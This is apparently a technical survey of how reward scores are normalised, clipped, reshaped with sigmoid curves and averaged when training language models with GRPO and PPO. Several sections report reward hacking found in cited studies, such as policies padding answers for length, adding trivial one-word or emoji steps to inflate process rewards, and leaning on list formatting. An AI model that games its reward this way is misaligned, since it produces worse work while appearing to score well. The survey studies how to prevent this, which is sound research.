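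Suppose an event has a 70% chance and the policy's forecasts cluster around 70%. If the event happens, the forecasts' scores lie close together. If it doesn't, they lie more than twice as far apart (the ratio is 3 to 7). The division enlarges the first kind of group relative to the second, so the policy learns too little from surprises. In large groups, according to Ye and colleagues, training aims at a distorted probability for each outcome k:

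q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / (σₖ + ε),

where q(k) is the true probability and σₖ the standard deviation of the group's scores when k happens. In this example the target moves from 70% to about 84%, so the division would teach a well-calibrated forecaster to be overconfident. With more than two outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecast or shift probability between outcomes. The mean-only version keeps the correct target.

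Ye and colleagues tested dividing by the standard deviation on GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 106 billion parameters. It worsened the probability scores but left the accuracy of the top-ranked outcome largely unchanged, so an evaluation that measured only that accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Why pass/fail rewards suffer less

When rewards are 0 or 1, the standard deviation varies little between groups that contain both passes and fails. In a group of eight, it ranges from 0.354 with one pass (again with n − 1) to 0.535 with four. Li and colleagues point out that the largest divisor is therefore only 1.51 times the smallest, so the division changes the relative weight of prompts only mildly. Groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails contribute nothing under either version.

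For an even group size G, the ratio is G / (2√(G − 1)), which increases with G. It is 2.1 for 16 answers and 4.0 for the 64 that *DeepSeekMath* used, so findings from groups of eight may understate the effect in larger groups.

Pass/fail rewards also avoid the change of direction in the example with three answers. Yang and colleagues prove that with such rewards, the average normalised update for a prompt points the same way as the gradient of the policy's accuracy on that prompt. Normalising only scales this gradient, by a factor that depends on the accuracy p. With ε set to zero, their formula for the factor reduces to the expected standard deviation of a group divided by p(1 − p). With eight answers, a prompt that the policy gets right 10% of the time gets 1.25 times the weight of one it gets right half the time, and a prompt it gets right 1% of the time gets 1.4 times the weight. In very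 large groups, these ratios rise to 1.7 and 5. This bias towards very easy and very hard questions led Liu, Chen and colleagues to stop dividing by the standard deviation.

Fractional rewards have no such bound. Li and colleagues train models to recommend films, books and music on Reddit, where several people reply to each request. One possible reward for a title is the share of repliers who named it. Suppose that, at some position in the list, one of eight generated lists names a title that 1 of 40 people suggested, and the other seven name titles that nobody did. The first list's reward is 0.025 and the others are zero. After the division, the first list's advantage is 2.47, the same as if all 40 people had named the title.

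In one run with Llama-3.2-3B and no control on list length, training on this averaged reward with the division went badly wrong. The KL divergence from the starting model rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. On a different model, with 2 billion parameters and a control on list length, the averaged reward did as well as a 0/1 reward over three runs. Li and colleagues therefore treat the fortyfold case as a worst case.

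A reward model's raw scores are continuous and can be arbitrarily close together, so only the constant ε added to the divisor limits how much normalisation amplifies their differences. The recommender experiments set ε to 0.0001, which is far too small to matter for most groups. A much larger ε would shrink the advantages in groups with similar scores and barely change the rest, but it would have to suit the scale of the reward model's scores.

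### Experiments without the division

The most direct evidence on learned rewards comes from Li and colleagues' DARLING paper. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 user prompts, with eight answers per prompt and Athene-RM-8B as the reward model. The reward was either the model's score alone or that score multiplied by one of two diversity measures. The first counts phrases that appear in no other answer in the group, and the second counts the other answers that differ in meaning from the one being scored. They trained each version with and without the division.

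| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard v2.0 creative writing (%) | Distinct answers on NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | yes | 48.74 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality | no | 52.57 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × new phrases | yes | 48.48 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × new phrases | no | 53.82 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × new meaning | yes | 51.64 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
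| Quality × new meaning | no | 55.15 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Before training, the model scored 31.92% on AlpacaEval and 7.1% on creative writing. Removing the division raised the score in eight of the nine comparisons and lowered it by 0.9 points in the other. The division made little difference in training on mathematics problems with 0/1 rewards, as the bound on pass/fail rewards would suggest.

The size of each gain is less certain than its direction. GPT-4o judged both quality benchmarks, and the creative-writing scores are uncertain by about 3 to 4 points either way, so the intervals around 61.1 and 68.1 slightly overlap. Removing the division also changes the average size of the advantages, and with it the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward, so some of the gain may be unrelated to noise.

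Weng and colleagues dealt with the confound by multiplying the mean-only advantages by 6, which kept them about as large as normalised ones. This is equivalent to dividing every group by the same standard deviation of 0.17. The group that scored 0, 0.5 and 1 then gets advantages of −3, 0 and +3, and the near-tie gets −0.3, 0 and +0.3. In a diagnostic run on a 7-billion-parameter policy, the two methods performed similarly at first, but the mean-only method improved faster and reached a higher peak, both on the training reward and on a test of instruction following.

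That is one comparison of training curves, and its reward unusually favours the mean-only version. The reward combines a language model's judgements against a checklist, an overall mark and automatic checks, all on a scale from 0 to 1, so there is less need to correct for unequal scales. With a reward model trained on comparisons, a gap of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on two different prompts.

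### The case for rescaling

Small differences in score can also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training progresses very slowly when a reward model gives a policy's likely answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks every pair of answers correctly. A less accurate reward model that spreads its scores more widely can therefore train the policy more effectively, and the paper's experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support this. The spread also depends on the policy, since a reward model that clearly separates one model's answers may give another's nearly equal scores.

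A bound in *RAGEN-2* explains why learning slows when a prompt's rewards are close together. With mean-only advantages, the gradient for a prompt can be no larger than a constant times the standard deviation of that prompt's rewards, so if the spread shrinks tenfold, the limit does too. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this dependence on the spread and lets the policy learn at the usual speed from small but accurate differences.

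A narrow spread of scores has at least two possible causes. The reward model may have squeezed real differences into a small range, in which case dividing by the standard deviation restores them. Or the answers may be about equally good, and the division then amplifies noise. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes extra information, such as repeated scores for the same answer or a known score gap below which answers count as tied.

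Wang and colleagues found that low-variance prompts should mostly get less weight when training agents. They trained four policies on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, updating each on a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance. The policy trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of test puzzles and the next solved 19.5%, while the two trained on the lower quarters solved 10.7% and 11.0%. They propose skipping the prompts with the least variance at each step, which raised average success for all four algorithms they tested.

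Yet the same study contains the strongest result against dropping the division. When no prompts were skipped, GRPO averaged 67.5% over four tasks and Dr. GRPO 55.8%. Nearly the whole gap comes from FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into holes and earns a reward only for reaching the goal.

| Task | GRPO (%) | Dr. GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| FrozenLake | 70.9 | 23.2 |
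| MetaMathQA (mathematics problems) | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 95.7 | 96.5 |

One possible explanation is that the division gives more weight to rare successes. If one of 16 attempts succeeds, the division roughly quadruples its advantage, from 0.94 to 3.87. If half of them succeed, it only doubles each success's advantage, from 0.5 to 1. This difference might matter most early in training, when the policy seldom reaches the goal. But the comparison doesn't isolate the division, because Dr. GRPO also treats answer length differently. FrozenLake's rewards also record success exactly, without a reward model's errors.

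### One scale for the whole batch

A compromise is to subtract each group's mean and divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch. All prompts then share a divisor, so small differences between near-tied responses stay small, and the divisor still adapts if a developer switches to a reward model with different units. Batch scaling does not correct for scales that differ between prompts, so code would still dominate in the example of code and condolence letters.

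In *Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared these choices on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and recommended this combination. They also found that dividing by the group's standard deviation generally worked well, but that dropping the division helped when a dataset's rewards were nearly all alike, as they are on easy problems.

The recommender experiments provide slight evidence for scaling by the group's own standard deviation rather than the batch's. Li and colleagues measured the share of people's suggested titles that appeared in the model's list of 20. At 2 billion parameters, group scaling scored 0.69 points higher than batch scaling when a title earned 1 if anyone had suggested it, and 0.58 points higher when it earned the share of people who had suggested it. With larger models, the advantage disappeared for the first reward.

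They also trained models on a reward that counts only one replier's titles, across ten combinations of model and dataset. Group scaling scored higher in six and batch scaling in four, and all but one of the gaps were below 0.6 points. The rewards were mostly 0/1 in groups of eight, for which the two methods should differ little. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the methods compare on a reward model's continuous, noisy scores, where the choice ought to matter more.

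### A different KL penalty for each prompt

Dividing a prompt's scores by their standard deviation, σ, also changes how far the policy may move on that prompt. GRPO keeps the KL penalty in a separate term of the loss, so the division doesn't rescale it. The trade-off between r/σ and β times the KL divergence is the same as between r and βσ times the divergence. The effective penalty coefficient is therefore βσ, which is smallest on the prompts where the scores differ least.

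In the earlier example, the answers scored 0, 0.5 and 1 on the first prompt and 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 on the second. If β is 1 and the scores are not divided by σ, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the best answer relative to the worst by 2.7 on the first prompt and by 1.1 on the second. The penalty keeps the policy almost unchanged on the near-tie, which seems right. If the scores are divided by σ, and σ is treated as fixed, the factor is 11.6 on both prompts.

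GRPO recomputes σ from the policy's current answers, so as the policy improves and its answers become more alike, σ falls and lowers the effective penalty. The penalty is then weakest late in training, when the remaining differences between scores are most likely to be noise. A fixed multiplier, such as the 6 that Weng and colleagues use, keeps the effective penalty the same for every prompt throughout training.

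A developer who wants to keep the division can instead subtract the penalty from the reward before normalising, as PPO implementations usually do. The division then scales the reward and the penalty by the same factor, so the trade-off between them within the group stays the same.

Changes in the relative strength of the KL penalty also complicate comparisons between methods. In the recommender experiments, the batch standard deviation at the start of training was 0.130 for the reward based on one replier and 0.059 for the reward averaged over repliers. Batch scaling divides by this standard deviation, so it enlarges a given gap 2.2 times as much in the averaged reward as in the single-replier reward. Li and colleagues note that the two runs therefore differ in the balance between reward and KL penalty as well as in the reward itself.

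### Scores as quantiles

Another way to put all prompts on one scale is to replace each score with its quantile, the share of the starting model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that scores at least as high as 90% of them gets 0.9, whatever its raw score. Balashankar and colleagues (2024) call this calibration in *InfAlign*. They then reshape the calibrated score to suit the way a system will pick answers in use, for example by generating several and keeping the best. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (QRPO), use quantiles as the reward because they simplify the mathematics of the KL penalty.

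Quantiles discard more than full normalisation does, because they lose the sizes of the gaps between scores. Like the results of a median threshold, they stay the same if any strictly increasing function is applied to the scores, and an absurdly high score gets at most 1. If the seven answers in the Wimbledon table represented the starting model's output, Djokovic and Strýcová, who are 0.4 points apart, would end up one seventh apart, and so would Strýcová and Hsieh, who are 6.5 points apart.

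If the raw scores have no ties, the starting model's quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt. The optimal policy weights each answer by exp(quantile/β), and the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one is

Z = β(e^(1/β) − 1).

For raw scores, this constant differs between prompts and is usually impractical to compute, because it requires a sum over all possible answers. For quantiles, it is the same known number for every prompt, and QRPO uses it to train the policy by ordinary regression. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the starting model is also the same for every prompt, at 1.3 when β = 0.1.

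That uniformity brings back the problem with near-ties. If all the answers to a prompt are equally good, noise in their scores still puts them in order, and the quantiles still run from 0 to 1. The optimal policy therefore moves as far from the starting model on that prompt as on one where the answers differ greatly.

GRPO compares each answer with others from the current policy, so the standard rises as the policy improves. Quantiles compare it with the starting model's answers, which don't change. Once the policy beats nearly all of those answers, its quantiles crowd towards 1 and differ little from each other, which limits how strongly training can push towards the reward model's highest scores. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would undo this by spreading the crowded values apart again.

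Estimating a quantile also takes extra answers from the starting model for every prompt. With 16 of them, the estimate for an answer whose true quantile is 0.5 has a standard error of 0.125, and all answers that score higher than all 16 get the same estimate. Developers can generate and score these reference answers once, before training starts, and reuse them at every step.

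## Does capping extreme scores prevent reward hacking?

A quantile never exceeds 1, however high the raw score. Clipping instead limits the score directly and preserves the differences between scores below the limit. Developers use clipping to avoid training the policy towards very high scores, which may reflect the reward model's mistakes more than the quality of the answers. The term "clipping" covers several different operations.

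| Kind of clipping | Rule for a score r | What happens as the policy's scores rise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | raise r to −c if it is lower, cut it to c if it is higher | more and more answers tie at c |
| Ceiling only | cut r to c if it is higher | more and more answers tie at c |
| Running limits | keep r within one standard deviation of the running mean | the limits rise too, with a lag |
| Percentile limits | keep r between two percentiles of the current scores | the limits rise at once |

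Only a fixed limit bounds how much the policy can gain by reward hacking, although it is stricter on some prompts than on others because each prompt's scores have an arbitrary offset. Running and percentile limits reduce the effect of single outliers, but they rise when a trick raises the scores of most answers. That may be why Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that running limits did not stop the hacking.

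Some developers clip the advantages after normalising them. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about text and images, keeps them between −3 and 3. It samples only eight answers per problem, too few for this limit ever to take effect.

PPO clips probability ratios rather than scores, which limits the credit for changing a token's probability only within one batch. The limit resets with each batch, so over many batches the policy can still move a long way towards a hacked answer. The limit is also one-sided, which is why *STAR-GRPO* (2026) warns that bounded advantages do not by themselves bound PPO's objective. If a token in an answer with an advantage of −1 has become three times as likely, its term in the objective is −3, whereas a two-sided limit of 20% would give −1.2.

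### Are the highest scores the least reliable?

If a score is true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, higher scores still mean better answers on average, so a cap only discards information. Capping makes sense only if errors do more damage at the top of the range.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which the reward model's errors average zero at every level of quality. Quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly, but on ordinary ones, with quality between −1 and 1, it makes random errors with a standard deviation of 2. Yet fewer than one in ten thousand of the answers that score above 5 has a quality above 1, because ordinary answers with large positive errors far outnumber excellent answers in that range.

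Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance report a result consistent with this in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They added five million prompts to an original million and saw no improvement. Their reward model compared each answer with a reference, which was a known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several answers from the starting model for other tasks. Answers to about 90% of the new prompts scored above 0.5, the score for an answer as good as its reference. But when the researchers read the high-scoring answers, they found that many were worse than the references and relied on tricks. They report that hacking was more frequent and severe at higher scores, but they give no counts, so the strength of the link is unclear. Instead of capping high scores, they trained on the tenth of the new prompts with the lowest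 scores.

A reward model's scores imply a probability that the policy's answer beats one from the starting model. Fu and colleagues compared this probability with how often DeepSeek-V3, a language model used as a judge, preferred the policy's answer. The two moved together at first, but the link weakened once the predicted probability passed about 0.8. That probability corresponds to a score lead of only 1.4 points, so scores may become unreliable well before they look extreme.

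### Heavy-tailed error

The KL penalty should keep the policy away from misleading scores, but Kwa and colleagues prove that it can fail completely when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) · P(error > x) → ∞ for every t > 0.

Their proof constructs a policy that behaves like the starting model except that it produces scores above some threshold T with probability c/T. These rare answers add roughly c or more to the average score, wherever T lies. The price is

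KL ≈ (c/T) · log( (c/T) / P₀(score > T) ),

where P₀ is the probability under the starting model. Suppose that P₀(score > T) is 1/T³ and that c is 1. Raising the chance of a score above 100 from one in a million to one in a hundred costs a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand costs only 0.002. Either change adds about 1.5 to the average score, so the same gain gets cheaper the further out the policy goes. If the tail is exponential, with P₀ equal to e^(−T), reaching the same probabilities costs 0.94 and 1.00, and the gain never becomes cheap.

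The resulting policy answers nearly every prompt as before. Its average score can be arbitrarily high, but its average quality is no better than the starting model's. Capping each answer's score prevents this. With a ceiling of 5, an answer that appears once in 10,000 prompts can add at most 0.0005 to the average. Kwa and colleagues point out that squashing the average score instead doesn't solve the problem, because rare extreme answers can still push that average up.

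They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On random token sequences, the smaller model's scores looked roughly normal, while the shape of the larger model's distribution was unclear. The larger model's scores looked roughly normal on 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. A search for high-scoring sequences found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write this sequence that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 from Llama. That policy's average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

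Heavy-tailed error is therefore a proven danger, but these two models show little sign of it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Quality fell in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality. No theorem guarantees that a cap helps in that case, so experiments have to test whether it does.

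### The ceiling experiment

Fu and colleagues tested a ceiling on reward scores with Gemma2-2B, a small Google model. They trained it with PPO on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset they filtered to about 33,000 examples. Their reward model scored the preferred answer higher in about 70% of test pairs. They replaced each score r with min(r, c), trying several values of c, including 5. They then measured the policy's win rate, which is how often DeepSeek-V3 rated its answers above the starting model's. Lowering the ceiling reduced the policy's raw score but improved its win rate. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect.

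Pursuing the highest scores did harm in this setting. It is less clear whether the ceiling did more than slow the policy down, because Fu and colleagues compared runs after equal amounts of training, not at equal distances from the starting model. A slower policy will look better once the faster one has begun to hack, even if the faster one produced equally good answers earlier in training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping, and a ceiling might do the same.

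### What a cap gives up

When scores are capped at c, the optimal policy for the penalised objective gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(min(r, c)/β). Answers that score above c all get the same exponential factor, so their odds relative to one another are the same as in the starting model.

Suppose the starting model writes a good answer that scores 5 one time in a hundred, and gibberish that scores 12 one time in a million. With β at 0.5 and raw scores, the optimal policy makes the gibberish 120 times as likely as the good answer. With a ceiling of 5, the gibberish stays 10,000 times less likely. The ceiling works here because the starting model rarely writes gibberish. If the answer that scores 12 were excellent but equally rare, the ceiling would keep it just as unlikely. And if every answer in a group exceeds the ceiling, all the advantages are zero and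 only the KL penalty remains, which pulls the policy back towards the starting model.

The effect of clipping depends heavily on where the limit is set. *ODIN* (2024) tested fixed ranges from −c to c while training Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, with GPT-4 as the judge. Because hacked answers tend to be long, it compared policies at equal average length. Some values of c beat training without clipping, but finding them took tuning, and a tight limit of 1 could hinder learning by hiding the difference between good answers and better ones. Reward clipping also made it harder to find the best limit on PPO's probability ratios, although a stricter ratio limit improved results by around 2.5 points on the study's win score when rewards were not clipped.

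In some tasks the extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent trained on clipped profits would have no incentive to consider the largest gains and losses.

### Exploits that score below the cap

Capping extreme scores cannot correct errors among ordinary ones. The baseline reward model in *ODIN* picked the preferred answer in 86.8% of pairs where that answer was the longer one, but in only 39.3% where it was the shorter. A policy can therefore raise its score by padding a mediocre answer, without reaching the cap. *ODIN* trained a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, then discarded the length output before reinforcement learning. This raised accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs only to 45.4%. Still, the resulting policies beat policies of similar length trained with the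 ordinary reward model, except when answers were unusually short, even though the baseline runs included clipping and length penalties and received more tuning. *One Bias After Another* finds that biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist in five strong, newer reward models.

A policy can also get around a cap on each score when the scores for many steps are added up. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution. No step could score above 1, but the policy learned to add trivial steps, some of them just a single word or an emoji. One solution scored 146 in total, while a correct final answer earned only 5 in the main experiments. Accuracy on the MATH test fell from 24.9% before training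 to 11.2% after one pass through the data.

A ceiling of 1 on each step would have changed nothing, since every step already respected it. Gao, Xu and colleagues instead subtracted a threshold η from each step's score and removed anything positive:

min(r − η, 0).

Good steps then score zero and bad steps score below zero, so padding cannot raise the total. They also tried replacing each step's score with the difference between it and the next step's score. When these differences are added up, every score cancels except the first step's, which padding cannot raise.

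Both repairs stopped the collapse, but they gained little over rewarding only correct final answers. When the model always chose the most likely next token, that simpler reward reached 30.6%, compared with 30.3% for clipping, 30.7% for differences and 31.4% for the two together. When the model sampled tokens at random, the repairs added about one percentage point.

### From a hard limit to a curve

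With a ceiling of 5, a rise from 4 to 5 counts in full and a rise from 5 to 6 doesn't count at all. A curve can reduce the credit gradually instead. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues derive their curve, the log-sigmoid from the Wimbledon example, from a statement of what training should achieve.

Let G mean that an answer is good. They want the policy to produce what the starting model would produce if one kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of answer y is then proportional to π₀(y given x) · P(G given x, y). An exponent controls how strongly training favours good answers:

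target(y given x) ∝ π₀(y given x) · P(G given x, y)^(1/β).

Training on a reward u with a KL penalty leads towards probabilities proportional to π₀(y given x) · exp(u(x, y)/β), which match the target if u = log P(G given x, y). A reward model trained on comparisons cannot supply the probability that an answer is good in isolation, but it can supply the probability that a judge prefers it to another answer. Wang and colleagues therefore call an answer good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer with score r_ref. Under the Bradley–Terry formula that probability is σ(r − r_ref), which gives

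u = log σ(r − r_ref).

The slope of this curve is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the predicted probability that the reference wins. A small increase in raw score raises the transformed score by almost the same amount for an answer far below the reference, by half as much for one level with it, and by a hundredth as much for one predicted to beat it 99% of the time.

At β = 1, raw scores multiply the odds of the answer that beats the reference 99.9% of the time by ten, relative to the one that beats it 99% of the time. The transformation cuts this factor to 0.999/0.99 = 1.01. For a rise in win rate from 10% to 50%, the factor falls only from 9 to 5. The transformation therefore shifts training from improving good answers towards improving poor ones.

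The factor of 1.01 assumes β = 1. The general formula is (0.999/0.99)^(1/β), which gives about 6 at β = 0.005, the coefficient Fu and colleagues use in their main comparison. With a weak enough KL penalty, a policy can still optimise for small differences among the highest scores.

The log-sigmoid curve also changes what happens when developers add up several rewards. Suppose one answer beats the helpfulness reference 90% of the time and the harmlessness reference 90% of the time, while another beats them 45% and 99% of the time. Their raw scores have the same sum, because the second answer's extreme harmlessness score makes up for its poor helpfulness score. If the two judgements are independent, the sum of the log-sigmoids is the log of the probability that an answer beats both references. That probability is 81% for the balanced answer and 45% for the other, so with β = 1 the odds of the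 balanced answer against the other improve by a factor of 1.8.

### How the log-sigmoid performed

Wang and colleagues trained two reward models with 220 million parameters each on Anthropic's public comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The reference for harmlessness was a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". The reference for helpfulness was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the same prompt. They estimated this percentile by sampling 64 answers per prompt and training two more models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores, assuming a normal distribution.

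They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, varying the KL coefficient to get policies at many KL divergences from the starting model. Two judges assessed the answers: a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and a larger PaLM 2 model that chose between pairs. The transformed scores produced better policies than the raw ones at every KL divergence, according to both judges. This is stronger evidence than the ceiling experiment because comparing policies at equal KL divergence rules out the possibility that the transformation only delays reward hacking. The larger reward model may share some of the original's mistakes because it was trained on the same data, but the PaLM 2 judge was not trained on that data and gave the same result.

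The answers changed as the derivation predicts. At similar KL divergence, the transformed scores led to fewer answers with very low or very high scores. The policies also relied less on the known shortcuts of formatting helpful answers as lists and telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

Neither part of the method worked alone on the helpfulness task. Subtracting the reference score without applying the curve made no difference, as the theory predicts for a constant offset. Applying the curve without subtracting the reference score gave worse results than using raw scores, probably because each prompt's arbitrary offset then determined where the curve flattened.

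Even a well-chosen reference does not guarantee success. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, which used a different model and dataset, the win rate still fell with the log-sigmoid.

### Preference as Reward

Fu and colleagues propose a sigmoid without the logarithm, which they call Preference as Reward:

reward = σ(r − r_ref).

The reference is an answer from the starting model to the same prompt, so the reward is the predicted probability that the policy's answer beats it. The default is to average this probability over ten references, though using one worked about as well. At the start of training, the policy and the starting model are the same, so most answers fall near the middle of the curve, where it is steepest.

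The table shows how much reward one more point of raw score brings, depending on an answer's lead over the reference.

| Lead over reference | Predicted win rate | Raw score | Ceiling at a lead of 3 | Log-sigmoid | Preference as Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

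The two curves are similar for good answers but differ for bad ones. The log-sigmoid falls without limit, so it penalises a terrible answer much more than a bad one. Preference as Reward stays between 0 and 1 and gives both answers nearly the same reward. This protects training from extremely low scores, but it also means the policy gains little reward for improving an answer that scores far below the reference.

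Fu and colleagues tried several S-shaped curves, and the centred versions consistently achieved higher win rates than the uncentred ones, in line with Wang and colleagues' finding. They also tried a steeper curve shifted to the right, so that it was nearly flat at the start of training. With this curve, the policy learned slowly at first and hacked the reward later. They report that Preference as Reward does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. It mainly keeps the policy good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop training before the answers get worse.

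### Can later normalisation undo the flattening?

A flat curve produces small differences in reward, but GRPO makes them large again when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Whether this matters depends on which answers are in the group. The table shows two groups of three answers before and after applying Preference as Reward with a single reference.

| Leads over reference | Normalised raw scores | Normalised sigmoid scores |
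|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 6 | −1.34, 0.27, 1.07 | −1.41, 0.67, 0.74 |
| 4, 5, 6 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 | −1.36, 0.36, 1.00 |

When one of the three answers is only level with the reference, the sigmoid's flattening remains after the division, and the advantages of the two strong answers differ by 0.07, down from 0.80. When all three answers are strong, the sigmoid squeezes their scores into a range of 0.016, but the division stretches them back to almost their original spread. Groups with only strong answers become common as the policy improves, which is also when the scores are least trustworthy.

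A hard ceiling avoids this weakness because answers that all exceed it get exactly the same score, and normalisation cannot separate them. *StructReward* skips any group whose standard deviation is below 0.0001. A similar rule could work for a sigmoid, but the threshold would have to be higher, because the sigmoid scores of the three strong answers have a standard deviation of 0.0065.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation keeps the flattening, but the policy may stop learning. In *SHIFT*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned video generators with reward models trained to tell real videos from generated ones, and subtracted the mean reward without this division. When they passed the reward models' raw outputs through a sigmoid, the scores were so close to 0 or 1 that the advantages nearly vanished and training effectively stalled. For example, raw scores of −8, −7 and −6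 become 0.0003, 0.0009 and 0.0025, so the largest advantage is about 0.001. The raw outputs, clipped for stability, gave useful updates.

Two features of *SHIFT* probably made the stall worse. *SHIFT* did not subtract a reference score before applying the sigmoid, so nothing kept the scores near the steep part of the curve. Its loss also includes an ordinary supervised term, which the sigmoid does not shrink and which may have outweighed the tiny advantages. The result is therefore evidence against badly placed curves more than against centred ones like Preference as Reward.

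Dividing by the standard deviation would have enlarged those advantages, but *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) argues that it also amplifies unreliable scores because it treats every answer in a group alike. In experiments on diffusion models, *GARDO* (2025) found that removing the division reduced but did not eliminate reward hacking, and improved results on measures outside the training reward.

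Fu and colleagues provide the closest test of a sigmoid followed by division. They trained four models with GRPO, using groups of five answers, and used GPT-5-nano to judge the results. With Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate under raw scores fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the reward kept rising. Under Preference as Reward, the sigmoid method, the win rate also fell but ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B, raw scores ended slightly higher, at 0.84 compared with 0.81. The two Gemma models showed only mild hacking, late in training, under either reward. The sigmoid helped less than it did under PPO.

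Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to PPO's value model, which predicts very large rewards poorly. Their training curves support this, since the value model's loss was smaller and steadier with the sigmoid. Their theorem adds little, because it bounds the variance of the total discounted reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount applied to later rewards, and at their setting of 0.999 the bound is one million. GRPO has no value model, but it also divides by the standard deviation, which could also explain why the sigmoid has less effect in the table. Running GRPO with the sigmoid but without the division would help separate these explanations.

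## Does averaging several scores make them more reliable?

Averaging is meant to correct wrong scores, whereas caps and curves only change how much each score counts in training. A developer can train several reward models and average their scores for each answer (an ensemble), or use dropout averaging on a single reward model. Papers sometimes call both methods ensembling, although they remove different errors. Both help less when the scores often err in the same direction on the same answer.

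### How much of the error averages out

Suppose that M scores for an answer each have an error with variance v, and that any two of these errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average is the sum of M variances and M(M − 1) covariances of ρv each, divided by M²:

Var(average) = v(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

If the errors are independent, averaging four scores cuts the variance by 75%. If the correlation ρ between errors is 0.8, the variance falls from v to v(0.8 + 0.05) = 0.85v, a cut of only 15%, and the typical size of an error falls by 8%. A hundred scores would cut the variance by 19.8%, and no number of scores could cut it by more than 20%. Averaging does not remove errors that all the reward models share, as would happen if they all overrated long answers.

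GRPO's normalisation further limits the benefit of averaging when all the answers in a group are equally good. Dividing by the group's standard deviation brings the remaining noise back to full size, so averaging shrinks the noisy advantages only if the developer leaves that division out. If the answers' true quality varies as much as the noise in a single score, averaging four scores raises the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.89 when their errors are independent, but only to 0.74 when the correlation between errors, ρ, is 0.8.

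### Dropout readings of one reward model

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from overfitting. At each training step, the program sets randomly chosen units to zero, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. After training, the program normally leaves every unit on and scales the weights down to compensate.

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving dropout on after training, a procedure called Monte Carlo dropout. The program runs the same input through the network repeatedly, switching off a new random set of units each time. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance, plus a constant for noise in the data, measures the uncertainty.

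Ideally, one would measure uncertainty by comparing the predictions of every setting of the weights that fits the training data reasonably well, but this takes far too much computation for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani prove that training with dropout approximates this method. Training adjusts the weights so that the family of thinned networks comes close, in KL divergence, to the distribution of networks that the data make plausible. Each pass with dropout on is then roughly a prediction from a different plausible network, and these predictions should agree where the data leave little doubt.

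This argument requires dropout during training, but Viswanathan and colleagues point out that developers usually train reward models without it. The thinned networks were then never fitted to the data, so the spread of their scores shows how sensitive the score is to missing units. The spread may be related to uncertainty, but it also depends on the dropout rate, since switching off more units generally widens it with the same training data. Viswanathan and colleagues call the estimate inexact but useful in practice, and use it to sort answers into levels.

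Using dropout to improve the score itself adds random variation that averaging then mostly removes. With dropout off, a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time, so there is no such variation to average away. Gal and Ghahramani cite earlier experiments in which an ordinary pass, with all units on and the weights scaled, closely approximated the average of many dropout passes.

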